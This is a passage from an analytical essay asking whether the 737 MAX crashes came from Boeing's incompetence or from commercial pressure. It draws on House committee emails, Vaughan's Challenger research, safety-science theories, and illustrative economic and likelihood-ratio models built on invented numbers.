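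The rebate was probably not Boeing's strongest incentive, although it is the most quoted number in the affair. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the rebate would have taken about 7 or 8 percent of the profit on Southwest's aircraft. At the peak rate of 52 aircraft a month, Boeing's profit on the MAX came to $624 million to $780 million a month. A one-month delay would therefore have held up more money than Southwest's entire rebate.

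Requiring simulator training could have caused this kind of delay. Even in January 2020, there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world. Southwest had three for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American had one for 4,200. In February 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, warned Leverkuhn and Teal, who ran the programme, that any requirement above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for early customers because they could not get enough simulators.

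Teal told the committee that Level B was a "design objective" and that the decision belonged to the FAA, but Boeing treated the matter as settled. Forkner listed Level B among the MAX's "Ground Rules" in 2013. In March 2014 a senior employee worried that some proposed new cockpit alerts might endanger Level B, which would have "very severe consequences" because Boeing had already told all its customers to expect no more than Level B training. That July, two years before the FAA decided, Boeing announced in a press release that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course.

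In May 2015 the FAA specialists in Seattle who assessed pilot training listed six new systems that might call for more training, and thought at least one of them would need a full flight simulator. MCAS was not on the list. They also complained that Boeing had argued for three years that it could not meet the latest certification rules because of the effect on training. The FAA nevertheless granted Level B in August 2016, after flight tests. It estimated that pilots could finish the course in about two hours, whereas Boeing had planned for up to 16.

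Leverkuhn and Teal defended the objective as a safety measure. Leverkuhn said a pilot might fly an older 737 from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX from Kansas City to Detroit, and should not have to keep remembering which aircraft he was in. This is a good reason to make the two aircraft handle alike, but a poor reason to want less training on the remaining differences. It also does not explain why Boeing gave a customer a financial guarantee about training.

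Both men said they had taken no part in the Southwest negotiations and knew little about the contract. If so, the $1 million probably did not influence them directly, but it didn't need to, because avoiding simulator training was already part of their brief.

### What the promise kept out of the cockpit

The best-documented omission from the 737 MAX was a system called synthetic airspeed. An aircraft normally measures its speed by comparing the pressure of air entering small tubes near the nose with the pressure of the surrounding air. If part of this equipment fails, the pilots can lose a reliable speed reading. Synthetic airspeed is a backup estimate that a computer makes, chiefly from the aircraft's satellite-measured speed over the ground, its angle of attack and the last known wind. Boeing had already built the system into the 787.

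In February 2013 a Boeing employee raised the idea of adding a synthetic airspeed system to the MAX. A technical pilot replied that it would drastically change an emergency checklist that pilots had to know from memory. Making it standard, he wrote, "would likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training". A year later, a Boeing engineering document recommended the system for both the MAX and the previous 737, as one of eight proposals for preventing pilots from losing control of the aircraft. Such losses of control had killed 1,493 people aboard Boeing aircraft between 2002 and 2011. According to the document, a false airspeed reading on the 737 could also set off the stick shaker, and the crew would be unable to cancel it.

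Managers still rejected the idea over cost and training, according to newspaper reports of an engineer's internal complaint, which are the House committee's source here. Staff reportedly raised it three times, and Teal made the final decision. Leverkuhn said he had not heard of the proposal until he read about it in the press. The engineer later told a Senate committee that his manager had argued against the system in 2015 by saying, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." We have only the engineer's word for this remark, and the manager may have been complaining about Boeing rather than agreeing with it.

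If the complaint is accurate, this comes close to knowingly trading safety for money, because engineers described a danger and proposed a remedy, and Boeing rejected it on commercial grounds. However, no airliner carries every available safety device, and synthetic airspeed would not have stopped MCAS. The committee suggests that a synthetic airspeed failure could have given the Lion Air crew another clue that an angle-of-attack sensor was faulty, but accepts that the Ethiopian crew had already identified the problem.

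Boeing also left out a modern crew-alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and helps them decide what to deal with first. Such systems have been common on newly certified aircraft since 1982, and the 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without one. Boeing asked the FAA for an exception, arguing that installing the system would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA agreed. Training was also a consideration, as Teal included the rule on crew alerts when he listed the threats to Level B in May 2013.

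This omission may have mattered more in the crashes than the lack of synthetic airspeed did, because the first officer of Lion Air 610 spent much of the flight on the wrong checklist. The regulator also knew about and approved this trade of safety against cost, so the omission is weak evidence that Boeing was unusually ruthless.

A smaller exchange, from July 2014, is more damning. Forkner advised a colleague working on pilot checklists to take the path "with the least risk to Level B" and to present a trimming technique as a basic, intuitive skill. The colleague feared that the technique was no longer intuitive for younger pilots or those who relied heavily on automation. "Probably true," Forkner replied, "but it's the box we're painted into". The emails were evidently about a different system from MCAS, but they show an employee agreeing with a doubt about safety and setting it aside because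 of the training target.

### Fewer test hours and a countdown clock

In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the MAX's avionics regression testing, which repeats tests on the aircraft's electronics after a change to check that everything still works. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours from flight-test support and 8,000 from the engineering flight-deck simulator. But the House committee doesn't say how many hours remained or name a problem that the missing tests would have caught. The 2012 cut also came almost four years before Boeing made MCAS more powerful.

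The same year, managers put up a countdown clock in the conference room where they held business and technical reviews. It counted down to the first time workers powered up a MAX in the factory and to the plane's first flight. Leverkuhn called it an "excitement generator" but acknowledged that it was also about the schedule, and that one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day". Larcker and Tayan report that engineers were producing technical drawings at roughly double the normal pace.

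The clock and Teal's award of shares after the first flight show what Boeing's leaders wanted people to care about, but they are less useful for explaining a particular decision. The MAX first flew on 30 January 2016, so both milestones had passed when Leverkuhn and Teal approved the stronger MCAS two months later. Boeing still had to get the plane certified and make the first deliveries, though, so the pressure probably continued.

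### Ed Pierson's warning from the factory

By 2018 the pressure had moved to the factory in Renton, near Seattle, where Boeing was raising production of the 737 from 47 aircraft a month to 52. Thirty-eight unfinished aircraft were standing outside the factory on 9 June, when Ed Pierson, a senior manager there and a former naval squadron commander, wrote to Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme. Pierson said that the workforce was exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading employees to bypass established processes, deliberately or without realising it. He said he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft, and recommended stopping the production line until workers could catch up.

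Campbell answered the next morning that quality came first and schedule second, and agreed that people should not come to work tired. It took Pierson more than five weeks to get a meeting. He later testified that when he told Campbell the military would stop work in such conditions, Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." After the meeting, Campbell wrote that he was already acting on the concerns, but he gave no specifics. Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early in August. The *Seattle Times* reported that by early September the factory was about 31,000 individual jobs behind schedule. Some work groups had asked about a pause, and managers had ruled it out, citing suppliers, airlines and the share price.

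Pierson's account is strong evidence of how Boeing's managers treated a warning that would have been expensive to act on, but it explains the crashes much less well. Engineers had settled the design of MCAS before the factory built either aircraft, so a perfectly assembled MAX would have had the same software. Rushed assembly could still have made a sensor or its wiring more likely to fail, but the faulty sensor on Lion Air 610 was a second-hand replacement that a repair company in Florida had rebuilt.

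### The merger and the share buybacks

Many critics start the story in 1997, when Boeing merged with its struggling rival McDonnell Douglas. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive. In 2004 he said he had deliberately changed Boeing's culture, "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, far from the engineers who designed its airliners. McNerney, who took over in 2005, was Boeing's first chief executive who was not an engineer, according to Communications of the ACM.

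Current and former employees told the House committee that financial and schedule concerns had gradually taken priority over engineering judgment during these years. Their accounts agree, but people who contact a congressional investigation after two crashes are probably not typical of the workforce.

The article in Communications of the ACM makes the more testable claim that the MAX followed McDonnell Douglas's strategy of upgrading old aircraft instead of designing expensive new ones. The history doesn't fit this very well. Boeing had launched the second and third generations of the 737 before the merger. After the merger, it designed the 787 from scratch, and in early 2011 it still intended to replace the 737 with a new design. American's telephone call explains the change of plan better than a merger 14 years earlier.

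The argument about share buybacks, in which a company returns money to shareholders by buying its own shares, has a similar gap. The economist William Lazonick calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019. Together, that is more than eight times the $7 billion difference between Aboulafia's estimates for a new aircraft and an updated 737. Boeing clearly could have afforded more testing and analysis. But when it chose to update the 737 in 2011, its main worry was the extra years a new aircraft would take. Lazonick said only that the payouts may have played a key role in underspending on safety, and the committee does not connect them to any decision about MCAS.

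### How close the money comes to MCAS

The hardest part of this case to prove is that commercial pressure caused the features of MCAS that brought down the two aircraft. Communications of the ACM says Boeing settled on one angle-of-attack sensor for MCAS because it was cheaper and simpler. But the MAX carried two of these sensors anyway, so the saving could only have come from software, testing and approval. The article also cites no document in which anyone gives cost as the reason. The House committee is more careful, attributing the lack of redundancy in MCAS to "faulty assumptions" and the missing synthetic airspeed to financial considerations.

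Two documents come closer to showing that Boeing put money before safety: Teal's email of May 2013 and the minutes from a month later, which record the agreement not to present MCAS as new. But the specific concern in the email was a change to the autopilot that MCAS had made necessary, and neither document was about how many sensors MCAS should use or how far it could move the stabilizer.

The training promise may plausibly explain why MCAS relied on a single sensor. Software that compares two sensors has to handle disagreements between them, most obviously by switching MCAS off and telling the pilots. That warning would need a new procedure, which might require training. Boeing employees worried about new alerts for this reason in 2014. In 2012 Boeing had sketched a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed to activate, then dropped it and used an existing alert. However, the committee's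 account of the training objective contains no email in which anyone turned down a second sensor to protect Level B. Such an email would come close to proving the case. Without one, we can only infer that the well-established pressure on the programme affected the fatal design choice.

### Is cost pressure enough to explain it?

Every aircraft maker has to watch its costs, and Airbus was competing for the same customers, so cost pressure alone can't explain why one aircraft was dangerous. Boeing's critics can answer that Boeing was in a worse position than Airbus because it had started later, its airframe left less room for big engines, and it had made a contractual guarantee about pilot training.

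Boeing's trouble with safety assessments appears to have begun before the race against the A320neo. Boeing designed the 787 as a new aircraft, without the constraints of the old 737, but authorities still grounded it in January 2013 after two battery incidents. The NTSB found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions, that FAA oversight was inadequate, and that both the FAA and Boeing's authorized representatives had missed serious deficiencies. Investigators later found similar failings in the MAX. The 787 also had severe cost problems, so money may still have been the cause.

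Defenders of commercial aviation can also point to its safety record. Larcker and Tayan put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at less than one in 45 million flights, and note that airlines encourage competition between manufacturers because it improves aircraft and lowers costs. Profit-seeking companies built what the FAA considers the safest form of mass transport. This is a good reply to the view that profit and safety are always opposed, but a weaker reply to a claim about one aircraft. Competition protects passengers when customers can recognise a dangerous product and buy another. Boeing's customers did not know that MCAS existed, and their only real alternative was Airbus, since the two companies sell about 99 percent of the aircraft in this market.

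The remaining objection is that one party's staff wrote the House report. This is a reason to be careful with its adjectives and its arrangement of events. For example, after describing how Boeing ignored Pierson, the House committee adds that Lion Air 610 crashed three months later, which invites readers to assume a connection it has not shown. The facts are more reliable, because the committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and published many of the emails and its interviews with Leverkuhn and Teal, so readers can check much of what it quotes. But they can't easily check what the staff left out. If other emails show managers accepting a delay or an extra cost for the sake of safety, a staff looking for the causes of two crashes had little reason to print them.

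## The view that commercial pressure produces incompetence

Robison's *Flying Blind* connects Boeing's mistakes to its pursuit of profit. *How decades of deskilling at Boeing doomed two 737 MAX flights*, a review in the South China Morning Post, says the book describes managers who hollowed out a great engineering company by cutting costs and firing thousands of engineers. If this is right, incompetence can explain the mistakes while commercial incentives explain the incompetence. The engineer who told a colleague that MCAS would shut down if its data were faulty evidently did not know how it worked. Commercial pressure may be why he didn't know and why nobody corrected him.

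Commercial pressure could produce incompetence slowly, by stripping a company of skill, or quickly, by determining what skilled people spend their time on. The evidence for the slow version is rather general. Sterman and Quinn report that Boeing laid off about 50,000 people between 1999 and 2003. After the merger with McDonnell Douglas, its top engineers reported first to their divisions' business leaders and second to the chief engineer. Understanding Society's *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure*, an early blog essay on the case, lists disempowered engineers alongside cost and schedule pressure. But none of these accounts identifies a departed engineer who would have caught the fault in MCAS, and the KC-46 tanker shows that Boeing still employed people who could design a safer version of the system.

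The quick version is better developed, and much of the thinking behind it comes from a different disaster.

### What Diane Vaughan expected to find at NASA

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven astronauts. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had failed, and hot gas burned through. A presidential commission learned that the contractor's engineers had objected the night before to launching in cold weather, and that NASA managers had gone ahead. NASA was short of money and relied partly on fees for carrying commercial satellites, so it could earn more by flying more often.

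The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for an example of organisational wrongdoing outside business. The Challenger disaster appeared to be "a typical case of misconduct", she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Her working theory was that competition and scarcity push organisations to break rules, that their structure gives people the opportunity to do so, and that regulators fail to deter them.

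Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, retraces how her hypothesis failed. She picked the three most controversial rule violations that the commission had alleged. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that the managers had acted in accordance with NASA's rules. She then went through the records of booster decisions from 1977 to 1985, and much of the other damning evidence changed its meaning too:

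- After severe O-ring damage in 1985, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager waived it before every later flight. Commission members thought he was ignoring a ban. Under NASA's rules, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception granted after that review.
- The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts and compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other shuttle parts, because NASA's procedure required engineers to judge whether the risks that remained were acceptable.
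- In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor, warned of "catastrophe". This was also the name of an official category for the effects of a failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts were in it.

A phrase in Boeing's emails that sounds like a confession to an outsider may have been routine to the people who used it.

### How a warning becomes normal

Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. She called the process behind it the **normalization of deviance**, and it worked roughly like this:

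1. A shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, and engineers treated the damage as a possible danger.
2. They found a local cause, fixed it, and used tests and calculations to show that the joint could tolerate that much damage.
3. They classified the damage as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again.
4. It returned safely, which seemed to confirm their analysis. The damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case, which could be a little worse.

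Several undamaged flights usually followed each fix, so the warnings never formed a clear pattern. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that accepted the damage, so managers had not forced those decisions on reluctant engineers.

Production pressure still mattered in Vaughan's account, but it worked by shaping what people considered normal. Engineers learn to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety, and nobody at NASA thought it deviant to make them. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachute problems than on the joints. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive equipment, whereas O-ring erosion "didn't have serious economic consequences". Financial consequences determined which problem got his attention, but he was not hiding a danger to save money.

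Vaughan argues that nobody outside the booster team intervened because of **structural secrecy**, the way an organisation's ordinary structure keeps people from understanding what others know. Before each launch, thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Safety officials depended on the engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

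Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* reconstructs the night before the launch, when all this came together. Thirty-four people at three sites joined a teleconference without video. The contractor's engineers had rushed to prepare their charts before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, and had not checked them together. NASA managers found errors in them. The contractor's team then left the line to confer, and its managers overruled the engineers and recommended launching. People at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people elsewhere expected a cancellation. All but one of the contractor's engineers left the call expecting more damage but not a catastrophe.

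After the Challenger accident, two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a clear correlation. The engineers already had the data but had not charted it. This was incompetence by any ordinary standard, but the engineers were capable people working to a deadline.

Boisjoly disliked Vaughan's account, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point. He had objected to the launch and others had not, so the situation did not determine what everyone did. Vaughan accepts that such pressures can also produce real amoral calculators and that people should answer for the harm they do. But she doubts that deliberate calculation is common, citing a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Public bodies are not profit-seeking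 companies, so the figure is a weak guide to Boeing.

Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy fits the MAX well, since information about MCAS was scattered among Boeing's departments and across the certification documents. Normalization of deviance, another part of her theory, fits less well, because it requires a series of warnings that turn out to be harmless, and MCAS had no record in airline service before 2017. The angle-of-attack sensors did have a record of faults, and engineers may have come to regard these faults as a nuisance without noticing that MCAS had made them much more dangerous. This is a guess, and no published email shows anyone reasoning this way.

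Conduct at Boeing also differed from conduct at NASA. Vaughan's verdict rests on her finding that NASA's managers followed their rules. Some Boeing employees agreed not to present MCAS to outsiders as new, which is harder to describe as following the rules.

### Drift, complexity and the limits of testing

The Danish safety scientist Jens Rasmussen described a similar process in more general terms in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the first goes bankrupt, one that crosses the second gives its staff more work than they can bear, and one that crosses the third has an accident. Managers push people away from bankruptcy, and people's wish to save effort pushes them away from overwork. Both pressures move them towards an accident. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps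 them up.

People usually can't see how close they are to the third boundary. A hazardous system has several layers of protection, so weakening one has no visible effect, and each can decay while people rely on the others. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had added heavy equipment, accepted too many passengers and overloaded trucks, put the crew under time pressure, and moved the ship to a port with a different kind of berth. Each was trying to be efficient, and none could see the combined effect. Rasmussen thinks that if someone had prevented the final error in an accident like this, another error would very likely have caused it later.

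Something similar happened with the MAX's protections. Boeing's engineers relied on pilots to stop MCAS, while the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it what was critical. But Rasmussen was mainly describing habits that slip gradually, whereas Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in a single redesign. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a computer simulation of his theory, reproduces the drift he described. This shows that his conclusion follows from his assumptions, but it doesn't show that those assumptions held at Boeing.

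The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He argued that some accidents are "normal", meaning they will happen sooner or later however hard people try to prevent them. They occur in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

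This theory is a rival to both explanations of the MAX, because if the crashes were inevitable, neither better engineers nor better incentives would have prevented them. In both crashes, one faulty angle-of-attack vane set off a stall warning and false airspeed readings around take-off, and then nose-down trim once the flaps were up. Engineers could have foreseen this with a standard failure analysis, although MCAS does look like a candidate for an inevitable accident.

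Perrow did not think that most disasters were normal accidents. *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) distinguishes normal accidents from the many disasters that involve failed regulation, ignored warnings and commonplace error. His later work also put more emphasis on the failures of executives, and he complained that cultural explanations neglect power. This is a useful correction to Vaughan, because if pressure made Boeing's engineers careless, someone with authority decided how much pressure to apply.

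John Downer, who studies technology at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* that tests and models can never reveal every error in a complex technology. Engineers building a system that fails only once in 10,000 hours must anticipate whatever might happen in that time. The critical systems of airliners fail less than once in a billion hours, which is far too rarely for anyone to confirm by testing. Downer calls an accident "rational" if it comes from a reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong.

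Manufacturers achieved this reliability, in his view, by studying their failures for decades and holding back from attractive innovations. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer adds that regulators can't fully enforce these practices, because they depend on judgments such as what counts as a "light modification". Managers have to pay for the practices but can't quantify the benefits, so a company under pressure would probably cut them first.

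Downer attributes the crashes to "avoidable design shortcomings" and does not excuse the MAX as a rational accident. But his account complicates the usual criticism of Boeing, because he considers keeping a proven design one of the habits that made flying safe. By that standard, updating the 737 was a fairly cautious choice. Boeing's error was to treat a powerful new function as a small change to an old aircraft.

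### Paying for speed when nobody can measure care

Economists have modeled how rewards can unintentionally damage work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for one task makes the worker try harder, but it also changes how they divide their attention among the tasks.

Suppose an engineer splits her effort between schedule work, *t*, and safety work, *s*. Schedule work means finishing drawings and meeting deadlines, which her employer can count. Safety work means looking for failures nobody has thought of, and her employer can't tell how well she does it. Each unit of schedule work earns her a reward of *p* in pay and promotion prospects. Safety work earns her no such reward, but professional pride makes each unit worth 6 to her.

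Effort is tiring, and each kind of work makes the other more tiring. Let the total cost to her be *t*²/2 + *s*²/2 + *ts*/2. She adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost her as much as it brings her:

- for schedule work, *t* + *s*/2 = *p*
- for safety work, *s* + *t*/2 = 6

Solving these gives *t* = 4*p*/3 − 4 and *s* = 8 − 2*p*/3. So if the company raises the reward for schedule work, safety work falls, although nothing about safety has changed. The last column of the table assumes that a unit of schedule work is worth 1 to the company and a unit of safety work 3. All the numbers are invented.

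| Reward for schedule work (*p*) | Schedule work | Safety work | Total effort | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

When the reward doubles, the engineer does three times as much schedule work and stops doing safety work. She is working harder than before, and everything her managers can measure has improved, but the company is worse off. She hasn't accepted any danger, because she no longer does the work that would reveal it.

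Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. They assume the builder cares only about his total effort and will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Any bonus for finishing on time then draws all his effort away from detail, so the owner does best to pay a fixed wage. They also find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. Boeing arguably did the opposite by making engineers answer first to business leaders.

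The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If work on one makes the other easier, a reward for one also encourages the other. Careful design can save time by preventing rework, so a deadline may give engineers a reason to catch faults that would otherwise delay the project. The deadline gives them much less reason to look for faults that stay hidden until after delivery, like the one in MCAS.

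There is little direct evidence of how Boeing rewarded the engineers who worked on MCAS. Neither the shares awarded to the chief engineer nor the former employee's remark about performance reviews shows that anyone on the MCAS team skipped an analysis to earn a better review.

### When nobody gains by asking

Motivated ignorance is a failure to learn something because knowing it would hurt the person who learned it. Imagine that an engineer could spend two weeks checking an unlikely failure, with a one-in-ten chance of finding a serious flaw. If she found nothing, she would be two weeks behind. If she found a flaw, the project might slip by months, and her managers would remember that she had caused the delay. If she never looked, probably nothing would happen for years, and the blame for a crash would be spread across hundreds of people. The check could save the company billions, but she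 has no selfish reason to do it.

Some Boeing employees describe a workplace like this. Sterman and Quinn quote Carrie Conway, an hourly worker on the 787, who had to go through four parts before finding one she could use. An inspector then estimated that two-thirds of the order was pitted and corroded, and stopped production. Conway and the inspector refused their bosses' demand to use the parts, and she says she was transferred out of the building over it. Kyle Smith, who had worked at Boeing for 30 years, said that managers asked employees for their views and then punished them or held them back for answering. These accounts are about the factory and the company in general, not the design of MCAS.

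The MAX engineers asked about faulty sensor data more than once, so they don't fit the simplest version of this theory, but they failed to check the answers. People under pressure are likely to examine an alarming answer more closely than a reassuring one, because an alarming answer means redesigns, tests and perhaps new training. The June 2016 meeting ended with a reassuring answer and no additional flight tests.

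Motivated ignorance can also become something worse, which lawyers call wilful blindness, when someone suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it. If the MAX's chief engineer did not ask how many sensors MCAS used because he feared the answer, he was close to knowingly accepting the danger, but if the question never occurred to him, he was closer to plain incompetence. An outsider would see the same failure to ask in either case.

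### Can any evidence count against this view?

The joint view leads to some different expectations from the other two. If Boeing's engineers were simply incompetent, some of their mistakes should have saved time or money, and others should have wasted money on needless precautions. If commercial pressure shaped their judgment, the mistakes should mostly have saved time or money. The known mistakes about MCAS do mostly fit the second pattern. However, crash investigators look for errors that made the aircraft less safe, and those are usually the cheaper ones. A fair test would need a sample of all the MAX's design decisions, including the overcautious ones, and nobody has published one.

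What people knew is better evidence. Under the joint view, managers should know a lot about whatever threatens the schedule and little about dangers that don't. An organisation that was merely bad at communicating should lose both kinds of information about equally, and an amoral calculator should have both. People throughout the MAX programme knew that one objective was to avoid simulator training, but the chief engineer says he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor.

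The view also implies that replacing people will not help much if the pressure remains. Vaughan ended her 1996 book on Challenger by warning that NASA was again cutting budgets and that history was repeating itself. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, and she attributes the accident to the same organisational causes. In January 2024, after Boeing had changed its chief executive, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Early evidence suggested that workers had left out the bolts, and Downer took this as a sign of a deeper change in Boeing's culture. But the Boeing case is weaker evidence for the view, because missing bolts and a badly designed control system are different failures.

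Critics can still object that the joint view fits any evidence. Its proponents can read fear in employees' emails as a sign that pressure made them callous, and confidence as a sign that pressure made them blind. Vaughan's work is open to the same objection. She rejected misconduct as the explanation for Challenger, yet concluded that the case still conformed remarkably well to the theory of misconduct she had started with. If a theory fits both rule-breaking and rule-following, we can't use it to determine which happened.

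Her research shows how to avoid the problem, though. She claimed that managers had broken particular rules, and gave up the claim when the documents contradicted it. For the MAX, the equivalent claim would be that the push to save time or avoid simulator training kept engineers from discovering what a failed sensor would do. Evidence against it would include records showing that managers offered time and money for a full analysis and the engineers still got it wrong. It would also include messages in which the people who approved MCAS recognised that it was likely to cause a crash, which would show that they lacked scruples rather than knowledge.

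Comparing the MAX with other Boeing aircraft would also help. The KC-46 tanker, for which Boeing had made no promise to airlines about simulators, got the safer version of MCAS, as we would expect if the joint view were right. But this is only one aircraft, and military requirements may explain the difference. Boeing's untested assumption about how quickly pilots would respond counts against the joint view, because Boeing used it on all its models. Blaming that assumption on decades of commercial pressure would be a new claim about the whole industry and would need its own evidence.

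## The disputed episodes and what they show about intent

Both sides in the argument over Boeing quote many of the same documents, and it is easy to read each one as confirmation of what one already believes. It helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence of intent. Five questions are useful:

- Who knew about the danger, and when? A warning counts against someone only if it reached them before they made the decision.
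- Did anyone name cost or schedule as the reason? People seldom write this down, so a document that does so is worth a lot.
- Did the error favour the company? An honest mistake can also happen to save money, so one cheap error proves little and a long run of them proves more.
- Did anyone hide information? People hide things that embarrass them as well as things they know to be dangerous, so it matters whether they understood what they were hiding.
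- What did people do once they knew? Ignorance is a plausible excuse before a crash and a much weaker one afterwards.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of finding that evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the other is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless for choosing between them. To update a belief, multiply the odds you started with by the ratio:

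new odds = old odds × (probability if they knew ÷ probability if they did not know)

The table uses invented numbers. Each row starts with a reader who thinks there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25) that the managers who approved MCAS knew it could easily bring down an aircraft, and then adds one piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Probability if they knew | Probability if they did not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate that they knew |
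|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing did not tell the FAA about a worrying test | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| A manager's email admits that MCAS could cause a crash and rejects a fix as too expensive | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |
| A thorough search finds no such email | 70% | 99% | 0.7 | 15% |

Silence about a test hardly changes the estimate of intent, because people also fail to report tests they consider unimportant. Finding such an email changes it a great deal, because innocent managers would almost never write one. Even guilty managers probably wouldn't write one, so failing to find it is only mild evidence of innocence.

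A likelihood ratio compares two particular explanations, so a document can be strong evidence that someone misled the FAA without being evidence that they expected a crash. Multiplying the ratios of several documents is also wrong if they all repeat one original statement.

Hindsight bias makes these episodes harder to judge. Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how easy it was to foresee. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls one engineer's question about the sensor "remarkably prophetic" and another concern "incredibly prescient". Both do read that way now, but the committee's staff knew what had caused the crashes when they searched the files. Boeing's engineers presumably raised many other worries about the MAX that never materialized, and nobody has counted them. It is fairer to judge a warning by what a careful colleague would have done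 with it on the day it arrived.

### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

On 1 November 2012 an engineer who worked on the MAX's stability and control emailed two Boeing test pilots about recent simulator tests. In these tests the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn, the extreme manoeuvre for which Boeing had designed the original MCAS. One pilot recognised the problem in about four seconds and recovered with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether pilots trained in the system, or aware of it, would react fast enough to justify a "hazardous" rating, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" because some would not.

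The word was an official category, like Boisjoly's "catastrophe" at NASA, and the engineer was asking which severity class to use. Here, though, the official meaning is as bad as the ordinary one.

Boeing settled on a "hazardous" rating for an unwanted MCAS activation during this manoeuvre, one class above the "major" rating it gave the same failure in normal flight. Between July 2015 and June 2018, it repeated the test result in six versions of an internal document on MCAS's requirements. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received these versions. Boeing told the House committee that it could find no record of anyone sharing them with the FAA.

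This could be seen as concealment. Boeing was relying on pilots to react within about four seconds, and it had evidence from its own simulator that they might not. The lower rating also favoured the company, because under FAA guidance no single failed part should be able to cause a catastrophe, and that standard would have been hard to meet with one sensor.

Boeing employees copied the test result into six documents for their colleagues to read, which they probably would not have done if they had wanted to hide it. The test involved a manoeuvre that airline pilots rarely fly, and Boeing ran it more than three years before making MCAS stronger. Teal, the chief project engineer, said he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. On this view, the test revealed nothing new.

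Teal's answer does not address the new issue of how often a pilot might react too slowly. The email describes two pilots, one of whom failed. If only one pilot in 100 were that slow, the chance of finding at least one among two would be 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent. So either Boeing had been very unlucky or slow reactions were fairly common. A competent team would have tested more pilots to find out, but the wording in Boeing's documents hardly changed in three years.

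Incompetence explains this episode better than profit does. The engineer asked the right question, nobody is on record citing cost in reply, and the two managers who approved MCAS say they had not heard of the test. The six documents should count as one piece of evidence, because engineers evidently copied the same passage from one to the next. Pressure may still explain why nobody reopened the question when the existing answer was convenient.

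The rating also depended on pilots being prepared for the fault. Although Boeing could reply that every 737 pilot already learned to handle a runaway stabilizer, the engineer's email had also considered what pilots would know about the system itself. Within a year, his colleagues were discussing how to say less about the system.

### The plan to avoid calling MCAS new

On 21 May 2013 Boeing employees logged a problem in their issue-tracking database. "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost," they wrote, because it meant changing manuals and training. They proposed looking into dropping the name MCAS and calling the system "revised speed trim". Speed trim was an existing 737 function that also moved the stabilizer automatically.

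In the end they kept the name for internal use. Minutes sent round on 7 June set out the rest of the plan. Staff would describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, since emphasising that it was new might have a "greater certification and training impact". They would also make sure a presentation to the European regulator matched this description. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

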